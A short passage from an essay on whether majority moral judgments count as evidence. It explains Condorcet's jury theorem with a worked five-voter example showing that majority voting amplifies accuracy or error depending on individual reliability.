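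Even then, the result would be evidence only if people's moral judgments are better than chance. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority voting can amplify error as well as accuracy. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time. That falls to 32% if each has a 40% chance, and a larger group will do worse.
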